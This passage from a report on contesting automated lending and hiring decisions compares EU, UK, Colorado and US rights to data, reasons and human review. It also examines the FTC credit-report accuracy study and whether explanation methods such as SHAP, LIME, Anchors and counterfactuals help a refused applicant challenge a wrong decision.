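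The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, told lenders in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex model does not excuse vague reasons, and that they can't tick the nearest item on the sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should check that it is still in effect. Even if it isn't, the statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons.

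Colorado's statute requires a plain-language description of the decision but does not mention reasons. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would require them. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers that they could not use a tool whose vendor cannot produce the principal reasons for an individual output. The attorney general issued a revised draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. In a comment on the revised draft, Thornhill still asked for reasons specific to each decision, and distinguished the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it.

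In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to be told "the main elements of the decision". Under the Platform Work Directive, which is stricter, a platform that suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay her must send her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

### The system's role and a human reviewer

Article 86 also entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision. Colorado's statute requires a similar description within 30 days of an adverse decision, and an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them. Federal credit law doesn't require a lender to tell applicants that it used a model.

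Colorado gives people who are refused an opportunity for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. The Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision, and requires the lender to tell them how to contest a refusal. Platforms must answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. Neither of the US federal credit acts requires a lender to reconsider a refusal.

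The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances, although limits remain where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act makes the duty to inform explicit but does not specify what the information must contain. People can still request a copy of their data and an account of the logic behind the decision.

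### Five ways a challenge can still fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that laws like these mostly address the first of five obstacles, any of which can block a challenge. In Aisha's case they would look like this:

- Opacity: the bank refuses her and gives no reason.
- Explanation without evidence: the bank says that her debts are too high for her income, but she can't check its figures or test a correction.
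- Evidence without a forum: she has the bank's record and her payslips, but nobody at the bank hears appeals.
- A forum without standards: somebody hears her appeal, but no rule determines what she has to prove.
- Standards without a remedy: the reviewer agrees that the income is wrong, and the bank does nothing about it.

Stewart overstates the second obstacle in places. Stewart writes that Article 22 in practice yields only explanations and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives consumers no means of verification. But the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them inspect and dispute a credit report. Neither law gives an express right to have the system rerun with the correct figure, which Aisha needs to show that the mistake mattered. Stewart proposes such a right, which would allow up to 50 what-if queries on the version of the model that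 made the decision.

Colorado's statute lets a person ask for a review but doesn't require the reviewer to reverse a wrong decision. It also creates no new right to sue, and an organisation that breaks the rules usually has 60 days to put things right before the attorney general can act. Only the Platform Work Directive requires a remedy. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.

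Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without access. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference once people had evidence. In four cases people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and they lost all four.

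Stewart says these figures can't show causation, because lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove and a strong case may win both the evidence and the judgment. The coding also weakens the figures. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims would probably win more often anyway. The counts also vary within the paper. One table has 13 finished cases without access instead of 11, and a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates is listed under access in one place and under no access in another. "Success" could mean a settlement of $50,000 or a regulator's finding, so the study measures how lawsuits and investigations end, not how often an ordinary refusal is corrected. The five obstacles are still a useful checklist for someone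 designing an appeal.

### The case for limits

Companies most often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but it ruled that the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Colorado lets the organisation itself withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the person that it has done so.

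The European approach is fairer in principle but slow. CK won a final Austrian ruling in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to send her. An organisation can avoid most such disputes by disclosing a person's data separately from the details of its model. The income a bank recorded for Aisha is hardly a trade secret, so the bank can tell her that figure without revealing the weights in its scoring model, which might be one.

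A second worry is that applicants who know how a system works may shape their answers to get through. Stewart replies that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical model, and that American civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of applicants to test landlords without the predicted abuse. The argument about queries is stronger for complicated models than for simple rules. Anyone could find Aisha's 40% ceiling to within one percentage point in seven queries by halving the range each time. But knowing the ceiling does little harm if the bank checks payslips, and an applicant who pays off debt to get under it has done what the bank wants. The risk is greater in fraud detection, where suspects may be trying to evade the system. Stewart would allow access there only through licensed representatives, and Colorado's statute exempts fraud prevention.

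Other people's privacy can limit what someone is told when she wants to compare her treatment with theirs. CK's expert, for example, wanted a year of other customers' scores. The Court said that such information, like trade secrets, should go to a regulator or court, which can check it without necessarily passing it on.

Neither side has good numbers on cost. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of its rules' cost, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, points out that the rules would become final only weeks before they apply. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle, or $40 million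 to $80 million in total. This is about one dispute a year for every 25 people with credit. People who have just been refused something would probably file disputes more often, and rerunning a model may cost more than checking a record. Printing the recorded income on a letter the bank already has to send should cost far less than either.

The table lists what a person who has been refused can demand. UK rights are broadly the same as those in the EU column, except for the rights under the AI Act and the two directives.

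| Disclosure | European Union | US federal credit law | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a system was used | Yes, for solely automated decisions | No | Yes, before and after the decision |
| Input data | A copy, on request | The credit agency's report, but not the lender's own file | Types, categories and sources, plus instructions for requesting and correcting the data |
| Main reasons | On request under the AI Act (start date disputed); automatic when a platform suspends a worker | Yes, in the notice or on request | Only if the final rules require them |
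| Counterfactual explanation | Not required, but a court may accept one | No | No |
| What-if query | No express right | No | No |
| General logic | The procedure and principles actually applied, on request | No | The system's name, version and developer, on request |
| Predictive multiplicity | No express right | No | No |
| How the output fed the decision | On request under the AI Act (start date disputed) | No | Yes, within 30 days |
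| Human review | Yes, for solely automated decisions based on contract or consent, and for consumer loans and platform work | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| How to challenge | Yes, for consumer loans | Only how to dispute the credit report | Yes, within 30 days |

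## Showing people the data used about them

People are better placed to check the input data than anything else an organisation could disclose. They know their own income, address and history, and often have documents to prove them. Aisha can't judge whether a scoring model gives debt the right weight, but she knows she doesn't earn $2,400 a month. A loan officer who handles hundreds of applications has no particular reason to doubt a plausible figure.

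A loan applicant can only check the data she can see. Freiesleben and colleagues describe how data reach a lender. The applicant supplies some, such as her age and the amount she wants to borrow. The lender already has other data in its databases, such as her past transactions, and gathers the rest from outside sources, such as public records and court judgments. Mistakes can enter at any of these points. Her employment status may have changed, the same debt may appear twice, or a court judgment may be about someone else with the same name. She usually knows only what she entered herself, and she may have made mistakes there too.

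People also don't always act on mistakes they can spot. Workers know roughly what they have earned, yet in Woodbury and Vroman's study, none of the workers wrongly denied benefits because of their recorded earnings appealed.

### When a wrong input is enough to reverse a decision

An error in the file is a ground for reversing a decision only if it changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues set this out as a theorem. Write x̃ for the data on file and x for the applicant's true data. Let d̂ be the decision that the lender's model produces from whatever data it receives, and d the decision that the data really warrant, given how much risk the lender has chosen to accept. The applicant has to prove that her true data are x, and show that the model would decide differently on them. If the model is also sound, meaning that d̂ and d always agree, then

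d̂(x̃) ≠ d̂(x) = d(x)

The left side is the refusal she received, and the right side is the decision her true data warrant. They differ, so the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard. This draws on an idea from the theory of knowledge, that a conclusion drawn from a false premise has no support, however good the reasoning.

Suppose another lender has no fixed debt ceiling and relies on a model alone. For someone whose debt payments take up r% of her income, the model estimates the chance of repayment as

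p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(4.6 − 0.05r))

and the lender approves anyone above a threshold of 90%. (These figures are invented too.) Aisha and two other applicants, Ben and Carla, have identical files, with an income of $2,400 a month and debt payments of $1,260. That makes r 52.5 and the estimate 87.8%, so the lender refuses all three. All three files contain mistakes.

| Applicant | True income | True debt payments | Estimate on the true data | Decision on the true data |
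|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | $4,200 | $1,260 | 95.7% | Approve |
| Ben | $2,500 | $1,260 | 88.9% | Refuse |
| Carla | $2,550 | $1,200 | 90.4% | Approve |

Ben can prove a mistake, but correcting it doesn't help him, so he would need some other ground. Carla has to correct both figures. The estimate is 89.4% if only her income is corrected and 89.1% if only her debts are, so she would still be refused if the notice showed her just one of them. The model approves anyone with Aisha's debts and an income above about $2,622, so she would still win if the lender disregarded her overtime and credited her with only $3,000. None of them could work this out from the file alone, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to run what-if queries as well as see their data.

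Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender could reject the assumption that the model is sound only by questioning the model it relies on. Aisha doesn't have to believe in the model herself to argue that the lender should have approved her by its own method. No model is right about everyone, but the proof needs less than the theorem assumes. It uses only the model's decision on Aisha's true data, so mistakes about other applicants don't affect it.

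A lender could still object that its model happens to be wrong about people like Aisha. Suppose 40 out of 100 equally accurate models would refuse her even with the right income. The lender would then have some reason to doubt that it should approve her, but it would have the same doubt about every other applicant with her figures, and it lends to them. Her better argument is then probably that the lender should treat her the same way. Whichever argument she uses, she has shown that her true data warrant a loan under the lender's policy, which doesn't guarantee that she would repay it.

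### What happened when people checked their credit reports

A credit report lists a person's loans, cards and unpaid bills. Credit bureaus compile it from information sent by lenders, debt collectors and public offices. In December 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Congress a study of how accurate these reports were. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) summarises that study and adds a follow-up. At the time, three national bureaus held files on about 200 million people, with data from roughly 30,000 suppliers.

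The researchers recruited 1,001 people whose ages, regions and credit scores broadly matched those of everyone with a credit report. Pilot studies had found that people with low scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have serious errors, so the researchers sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25.

An assistant telephoned each participant and went through all three bureaus' reports with them. If a participant disputed an item that could affect a credit score, the assistant wrote a letter to the bureau for the participant to sign and post. The letters resembled a template that anyone could download, so the bureaus could not tell from them that a dispute came from the study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports. FICO, whose credit score most US lenders used, calculated how any changes had affected the participant's score.

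| Stage | People | Share of all participants | Share of those who disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their reports | 1,001 | 100% | – |
| Found and disputed a possible error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% | 100% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% | 79% |
| Saw a score change | 129 | 13% | 49% |
| Saw a score rise | 120 | 12% | 46% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% | 20% |

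A risk tier is a range of scores that a lender treats alike, for instance by offering the same interest rate on a car loan. Most corrections made little difference by this measure. More than half of the people whose scores changed had a change of fewer than 20 points, and nine people's scores fell. But a small change can matter to someone near the edge of a tier, as it did for Carla in the invented example.

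The 79% is encouraging, but it measures changed reports rather than reversed decisions, and the researchers did not follow anyone's loan applications. They also could not independently check which entries were wrong, so they counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This could count accurate entries as errors, since a bureau might remove an entry only because nobody confirmed it. It could also miss real errors, since 56 people got no change and 109 got only some of the changes they wanted, and some of the remaining entries may have been wrong.

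The study also can't isolate the effect of seeing the data, because participants had an assistant to read the reports with them, a ready-made letter and a payment for taking part, and there was no comparison group without this help. Someone who receives a credit report after a refusal and reads it alone would probably find and dispute fewer errors. But refused applicants may have more errors to find, because their scores tend to be lower.

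About a year later, the researchers interviewed 121 of the people who still had disputed entries on their reports, roughly two-thirds of those eligible. By then, 37 accepted that the bureau had been right. People know their own histories well but not perfectly, so an organisation can't simply accept every correction they send in.

The other 84 still believed that their report contained a mistake. Of these, 42 planned to give up and 38 planned to continue. The most common reason for abandoning a dispute, at 40%, was that the entry wasn't important or the person had lost interest. Lack of time accounted for another 23%. Giving up may have been sensible where an entry had little effect on a score, but the researchers relied on people's own accounts and didn't test that. Corrections that the bureaus made nearly always lasted. The researchers obtained new reports for 202 people a year after a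 successful dispute, and only two had a deleted item reappear.

These figures describe a system that has since changed. The credit bureaus' trade association told the FTC that, after the 2012 study, it introduced a new version of the system that passes disputes to lenders. Lenders could see the documents consumers sent and had to look at them before finishing an investigation. By the end of 2013, people could also upload documents online. The follow-up interviews concerned the original disputes, so they can't show whether these changes helped. Stewart recently estimated that there are about 8 million disputes a year, but that figure doesn't show how many succeed.

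### Why a corrected file may not reverse the decision

When a credit bureau corrects a report, that doesn't reverse a loan refusal based on the old version, and US federal credit law doesn't require the lender to reconsider. The applicant may have to apply again, and by then the interest rate may be higher or the seller may have found another buyer.

Many corrections would not change a lender's decision even if the lender reconsidered it. Suppose that lenders had refused all 262 people in the FTC study who disputed an entry, purely because of their scores before the dispute. Only the 120 whose scores rose could have gained from reconsideration, and the rise would often have been too small to change the decision. An organisation that asks people to check their data should therefore rerun the decision when it accepts a correction. Otherwise, the person has to guess whether the correction is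 worth pursuing further.

Inferred data are harder to correct. A system or another company has worked them out about a person, rather than recording them as facts. A bank might estimate Aisha's living costs from her postcode and household size, label her income "unstable" because of the pattern of her deposits, or buy a score from a credit agency. The theorem applies only if there is a true value to replace the one on file, and inferred data may not have one.

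Aisha could answer an estimate of her living costs with bank statements, because there is a real amount to compare it with. A label such as "unstable" is harder to contest, because she would need to know how the bank defines it, for instance as income that varies by more than 20% from month to month, and which deposits the bank counted. A prediction that she will miss payments can't yet be true or false, so she can only check the facts behind it. A different company may hold those facts, as SCHUFA did when it supplied a score to OQ's lender.

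Correcting the underlying fact may not be enough either. If the bank had Aisha's postcode wrong and fixed it, her file could still contain living costs estimated from the old postcode. The bank would have to recalculate the estimate before it reran the decision.

### Finding out which company holds the record

Someone who suspects a mistake may write to the wrong company, particularly when one firm takes the application and another decides. In one such arrangement, an employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied for a loan under Poste's BancoPosta brand, and Deutsche Bank, the lender, refused her.

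In her complaint to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, she said the form had no space for her salary. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) quotes her explaining that Poste gave the bank that figure directly. Nothing suggests the figure was wrong, but if it had been, the mistake would have reached the bank without her entering it. The bank also used a credit information system, a shared database of people's borrowing, so her data came from at least two places.

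Kerry Thornhill read both of the authority's decisions for Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026). The bank told the authority that applicants learn only the final result, through Poste, and do not see the bank's analysis of their creditworthiness. The bank could send Poste a free-text note giving the reasons for a refusal, so that Poste could explain them to the applicant. In this case the note included information from the credit database. The applicant complained that the bank had entered her existing commitments and net income on a platform where Poste staff who handled loans could read them. If both accounts are right, her colleagues at Poste could see figures from her file that the normal process would not have shown her.

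Her January 2024 complaint named only Deutsche Bank. Rijo reports that the authority's staff asked whether she wanted to include Poste, because their first look at the case suggested they should investigate both companies. She agreed. On 7 October 2026, the authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000.

The companies' contracts called each of them a "processor", a firm that handles data on another's behalf. The authority found that both used the data for their own purposes, so their privacy notices should have told applicants that each received it. Poste defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", the idea that people stop reading long notices, but the authority did not accept that as a reason for leaving out who received the data.

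The decisions concern privacy notices. As Contestability stresses, they don't find that a system refused the loan automatically, and they don't assess whether the applicant received adequate reasons. She had asked the companies to delete her data, and both did so during the investigation. People who want to contest a refusal should get a copy of their data before asking for its deletion, because deletion could destroy the record they need to prove a mistake.

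Contestability suggests that a notice naming both companies would at least tell a refused applicant where to send a request. The notice would not tell her which company to ask about each item. If her salary were recorded incorrectly, Poste would have to correct it and Deutsche Bank would have to decide again. If an old loan were recorded incorrectly, she might need to contact the credit database or the lender that reported it, and then go back to Deutsche Bank.

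### What a usable data disclosure contains

A list of the data, item by item, would deal with most of these problems. Aisha's might look like this, with invented dates and some invented entries:

| Item | Value used | Source | Date | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income before tax | $2,400 | Bank staff typed it from her application form | 4 May | Send the bank two recent payslips |
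| Monthly debt payments | $1,260 | A credit report, with the bureau's name and address | 2 May | Dispute it with the bureau, and send the bank proof of the right amount |
| Time in current job | 6 years | Her application form | 4 May | Send the bank a letter from her employer |
| Monthly living costs | $1,350 | The bank's estimate, from her postcode and a household of two | 5 May | Correct the postcode or household size, or send three months of bank statements |

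The values shown have to be the ones the system used, labelled so that people can check them against their own records. If the first row said only "income", Aisha might compare a pre-tax figure with her take-home pay, and then report a mistake that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

Knowing the source of an entry tells a person where to send a correction and can help them recognise the entry. In the FTC study, more than 80% of disputes about debts in collection were claims that the debt belonged to somebody else. Some of these may have been the borrower's own debts, which had passed to a collection firm whose name they didn't know. Naming the original lender as well would help people distinguish their own debts from somebody else's.

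If the data are dated, people can tell whether they were already out of date when the decision was made or whether circumstances changed later. If Aisha paid off a loan on 20 April and the report of 2 May still included it, the bank used wrong data and she has grounds to contest the refusal. If she paid it off on 20 May, the data were right when the bank decided, and she should apply again.

The bank should mark the living costs as an estimate and list the facts behind it, as the last row does. Otherwise, Aisha might assume that the $1,350 came from her statements and look for a transaction that doesn't exist. If the estimate comes from another company, the bank should name that company in the list and say how to get the facts it used.

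A real model may use hundreds of items, and few people would read them all. The bank could list the items that counted most against the applicant first and provide the rest on request. The applicant could then miss a mistake further down the list, and Carla needed to correct two entries to win. The FTC study doesn't show how long the list should be, because an assistant took every participant through their full reports. A trial could compare a short list with a full one and count the decisions corrected under each. Either way, the bank should send the list only to the applicant, who may not want her family or colleagues to see her debts.

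The bank also has to tell people what it did about their corrections and why. Of the 121 people in the FTC follow-up, 49 said they never heard that the bureau was leaving an entry unchanged. Another 56 remembered a reply, but 29 of them said it gave no explanation. People may have forgotten some letters after a year, but the FTC recommended that the bureaus improve their notices. In a useful reply, the bank would tell Aisha whether it now accepts that she earns $4,200, what evidence it relied on if it doesn't, and what the system decided when the bank reran her application with the right income.

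## Giving main reasons and counterfactuals

A refused applicant who receives a full list of input data has to work out which entries mattered. A notice with main reasons identifies a few of them, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. Both are quick to read, and software can produce them for almost any model. But researchers designed most of these methods to describe a model or help people do better next time. It is less clear how much they help someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

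### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose another lender uses a points system. Each applicant starts with 100 points and loses 1 point for each percent of her income that goes to debt payments. She gains 2 points for each year in her current job, up to ten years, and loses 6 for each application for credit in the past year. The lender approves anyone with at least 60 points.

Aisha applies, and somebody again types her monthly income as $2,400 instead of $4,200. Her debt payments of $1,260 are 52.5% of the typed figure. She has been in her job for six years and has made two recent applications, so she scores 100 − 52.5 + 12 − 12 = 47.5, and the lender refuses her. With her real income she would have scored 70.

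Reason codes are standard phrases for the factors that made an applicant lose the most points. To count lost points, the lender has to compare the applicant with somebody. Suppose the typical approved applicant spends 25% of her income on debts, has eight years in her job and has made one application, which gives her 85 points. Aisha has 37.5 fewer: 27.5 for her debt ratio, 6 for her applications and 4 for her time in the job. Her notice would list those three reasons in that order. If the lender instead compared her with the average of all applicants, who has a debt ratio of 35%, four years in the job and three applications, only her debt ratio would count against her and appear in the notice, even though her file and the points system are the same.

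In more complex models, factors interact, so you can't read off how many points each one took off the score. The Shapley method, from game theory, starts with the reference applicant and swaps in Aisha's data one item at a time, in every possible order. Each item's Shapley value is its average effect on the score. Suppose the reference applicant is a typical approved applicant who earns $4,000 and pays $1,000 on debts. Swapping in Aisha's recorded income lowers the score by 16.7 points before her debt payments are swapped in and by 21 after, an average of 18.8. Her debt payments lower it by an average of 8.7. The top reason is now "income too low". SHAP, a popular software method, estimates these values for large models.

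LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of Aisha's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For files close to hers, an extra $100 of income adds about 2.2 points to the score and an extra $100 of debt payments subtracts about 4.2. Debts seem to matter more than income here, the reverse of the Shapley ranking. Both rankings are accurate, but LIME measures how the score responds to small changes in her file, while Shapley values measure how her differences from someone else affect the score.

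An Anchor is a rule that leads to the same decision for nearly every similar applicant who meets it. For Aisha, one such rule is "debt payments above 48% of income, and at least two recent applications". An applicant who meets this rule would not reach 60 points even with ten years in a job.

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would reverse the decision. Aisha needs 12.5 more points, and either a recorded income of $3,150 or recorded debt payments of $960 would give her those points. If the software changes one item at a time and treats every dollar alike, it picks the debt payments, because they would change by $300 and her income would change by $750.

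Aisha's real debt ratio is 30%, so the Anchor would show her at once that the lender has made a mistake, and "income too low" would direct her to the incorrect entry. The counterfactual about debt payments would do neither. If the lender printed "$2,400" beside whichever reason it gave, the choice of explanation method would matter much less.

### Reasons that would not change the decision

Two of the three reasons on Aisha's first list could not have changed the result alone. She would have scored 59.5 with no recent applications, and 55.5 with ten years in her job. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measures how often this happens.

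A factor's responsiveness is the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In a small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that factor scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

The researchers then trained models on three public credit datasets and used LIME and SHAP to list four reasons for each refused applicant. The table shows the share of lists in which no single factor could have changed the decision.

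| Data | Type of model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, 5,842 people | Logistic regression | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| | Boosted decision trees | 93.2% | 82.3% |
| German credit, 1,000 people | Logistic regression | 91.7% | 100% |
| | Boosted decision trees | 100% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 120,268 people | Logistic regression | 65.5% | 46.8% |
| | Boosted decision trees | 41.8% | 43.3% |

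For many of these people, no list could have done better. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, only 41.0% of refused applicants could have won approval by changing one factor. Another 36.8% would have had to change two or more, and 22.2% had no way to get approved. Among the 41.0% who had a useful factor, LIME listed one for about 18% and SHAP for about 55%. SHAP did worse on the German data, where 74.2% of refused applicants had a useful factor under logistic regression and SHAP listed it for none of them. Leaving out factors that nobody can change cut the share of useless SHAP lists under logistic regression from 100% to 65.1% on the German data, but only from 77.3% to 70.3% on the home-equity data. These results come from public data, so they show what the methods tend to produce rather than what lenders' letters contain.

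Such a list is a serious problem for recourse. Someone might spend a year paying off a card because the notice mentioned it, then reapply and be refused again. A person contesting the decision wants to know instead whether an entry is wrong, or whether the lender should have considered it at all, whether or not she could change it. Cheon and colleagues count age as unresponsive, for example, but an applicant can dispute a wrong date of birth. In another of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings, although 20 of the 70 older people in the data repaid. A notice that listed age would offer those applicants no recourse, but it might be the best evidence they could get for a discrimination complaint.

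Responsiveness still matters somewhat to a challenge. If the lender had wrongly counted someone else's two credit applications as Aisha's, correcting only that error would leave her half a point short.

The remedy that Cheon and colleagues propose could make contesting harder. They would list only responsive factors, meaning those a person could change to get a different result. When a person's result cannot change, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators instead. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 59% of refused applicants would get no list, and some of them would lose their only clue to an error in their records. A better notice would give the main reasons and separately list which changes, if any, would help next time.

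Even responsive factors can make strange advice. One applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 could get approved only if her income fell by at least $581. Another was using 99% of her available credit, and the model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. These results are a poor basis for financial planning, but they would make most people suspect that the model is faulty.

### The case for using explanations in an appeal

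Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argued that an explanation should help a person act, even if she never learns how the system works. It should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what could change the result in future. A counterfactual seems to serve all three purposes. The organisation does not have to reveal its model, and the person does not need to know any statistics. Huang and Grote point out that children learn, between the ages of about five and twelve, to reason about what might have happened.

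It can also expose a mistake at once, as the $3,150 figure would for Aisha. Wachter and colleagues said such information about the key variables could help people use their right to contest but, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, did not work out when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, gave the fullest account of how an explanation could lead to a challenge. They separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, even with full access to it. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. LIME and similar methods address the first problem by describing the rules. People then use intuition to judge whether the rules are any good. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's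 chances, she will probably think the model has gone wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a real example when they trained a decision tree on data about German borrowers and searched the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual. The tree had refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. Suspicion would have been justified, because the tree was right about only 68% of the people in its test data. Approving everybody would have been right slightly more often, since 70% of the borrowers were good risks.

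Selbst and Barocas are wary of relying on intuition to judge a model's rules. People can recognise rules that are obviously good or bad, but lenders value machine learning partly because it finds real patterns that nobody would have guessed. When a pattern is strange but not obviously wrong, a person can't tell from the explanation whether it is real. Selbst and Barocas therefore want organisations to document how they developed a model, including the options they rejected.

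### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even an explanation that clashes with a sound intuition doesn't show that the decision about this applicant was wrong. They distinguish four claims she might make, listed here from the strongest ground for reversing the decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision doesn't match the facts: she would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
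| Epistemically contestable | The decision doesn't match what her true data warrant at the lender's chosen level of risk | Wrong input data; predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone with similar data | A counterfactual or an Anchor that clashes with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone with similar data | LIME weights that clash with a sound intuition |

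If the data in her file are correct, each of the lower three levels implies the one below it. A wrong decision about her is a wrong decision somewhere in her neighbourhood, and a wrong decision requires a wrong estimate. The reverse doesn't follow. Three theorems show how much each kind of explanation can help her establish.

Theorem 1 applies to counterfactuals the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Here x is the applicant's data and x_c is a counterfactual close to it. As before, d̂ is the model's decision and d is the decision that the data warrant. If the intuition holds for this pair, then d(x) = d(x_c). But the model gives a counterfactual a different decision by definition, so d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x_c). The model must therefore be wrong about one of the two, though the argument doesn't show which.

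Theorem 2 concerns LIME and the intuition that more of some factor, such as income, never makes a person a worse risk. Suppose LIME gives that factor a negative weight w. If the model's estimates were correct for everyone nearby, they would never fall as the factor rose, so LIME's downward-sloping formula would fit them badly. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the formula's average squared error would be at least the variance of the product of w and the factor, provided that LIME varies the factors independently. If the error is smaller than that, some estimate nearby must be wrong. But a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. For example, a lender with a 50% threshold correctly approves someone whose chance of repayment is 55%, even if the model estimates it at 90%.

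Theorem 3 concerns Anchors and the intuition that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. Suppose that people with long, steady employment deserve approval but, according to an Anchor, the model refuses 95% of similar applicants with high debts. Then at most 5% of similar applicants can have high debts and still be approved. If more than 5% have both high debts and steady employment, the model must refuse some people who deserve approval.

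Freiesleben and colleagues also give a counterexample for each theorem. In the first, a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and equals her true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong. It estimates 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. The refused applicant, here called Dana, has x = 0.20. The counterfactual here is 0.26 instead of the original 0.25, because at 0.25 the model's estimate is exactly 0.5, which is too low for approval. Eli is not in their example.

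| | x, the true chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dana's counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| Eli | 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |
| Eli's counterfactual | 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |

How close a counterfactual is to an applicant's own case doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake. Suppose Dana and Eli are both refused, and each learns that the model would have approved somebody almost identical, with the match equally close for both. Dana is right that she and the other person should get the same decision, but both should be refused, so the model's mistake is approving the other person. In Eli's case, the refusal is the mistake.

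### How much depends on the definitions

The theorems are sound, but their conclusion is narrower than "explanations can't help people win".

Eli has one advantage over Dana. According to his counterfactual, he would have done better with a lower x, whereas she needed a higher one, as anyone would expect. If a higher x always makes someone a better risk, the lender can defend refusing Eli only by admitting that it would be wrong to approve the person at 0.74. The German applicant could make the same argument, because the lender could defend refusing the smaller loan only by admitting that it would be wrong to approve the larger one. This doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, since the lender might really have to refuse in both cases, but few lenders would want to argue that.

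Where Theorem 1's assumption holds, exactly one of two known decisions is wrong, and without other evidence each is about equally likely to be the wrong one. An even chance would not meet Huang and Grote's standard for overturning a decision, but it should easily meet their standard for starting a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, but they call it a weak signal because most models make mistakes somewhere. Theorem 1 gives the applicant better odds than that suggests, because it narrows the error to one of two known decisions.

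It is hard to know whether the assumption holds. Any lender with a threshold treats some nearly identical people differently, and is often right to. In the example, the lender should refuse somebody at 0.49 and approve somebody at 0.51. A close counterfactual may therefore show only that an applicant nearly qualified. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old, whose legal capacity to borrow differs greatly despite the small difference in age.

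Theorem 3 is more fragile. It describes a person "to whom the reason rule A applies", and a reason rule states facts that are sufficient for a decision. If steady employment is sufficient for approval, and a refused applicant has it, then the lender was wrong to refuse her, and she has reached the second level without an Anchor. The counterexample avoids this by using a person at 0.55, whom the rule does not cover because it is about people below 0.5. The theorem's modest conclusion is therefore right only for people the rule does not cover. In practice, the applicant would have to persuade the lender that the rule has no exceptions, which will usually be the harder task.

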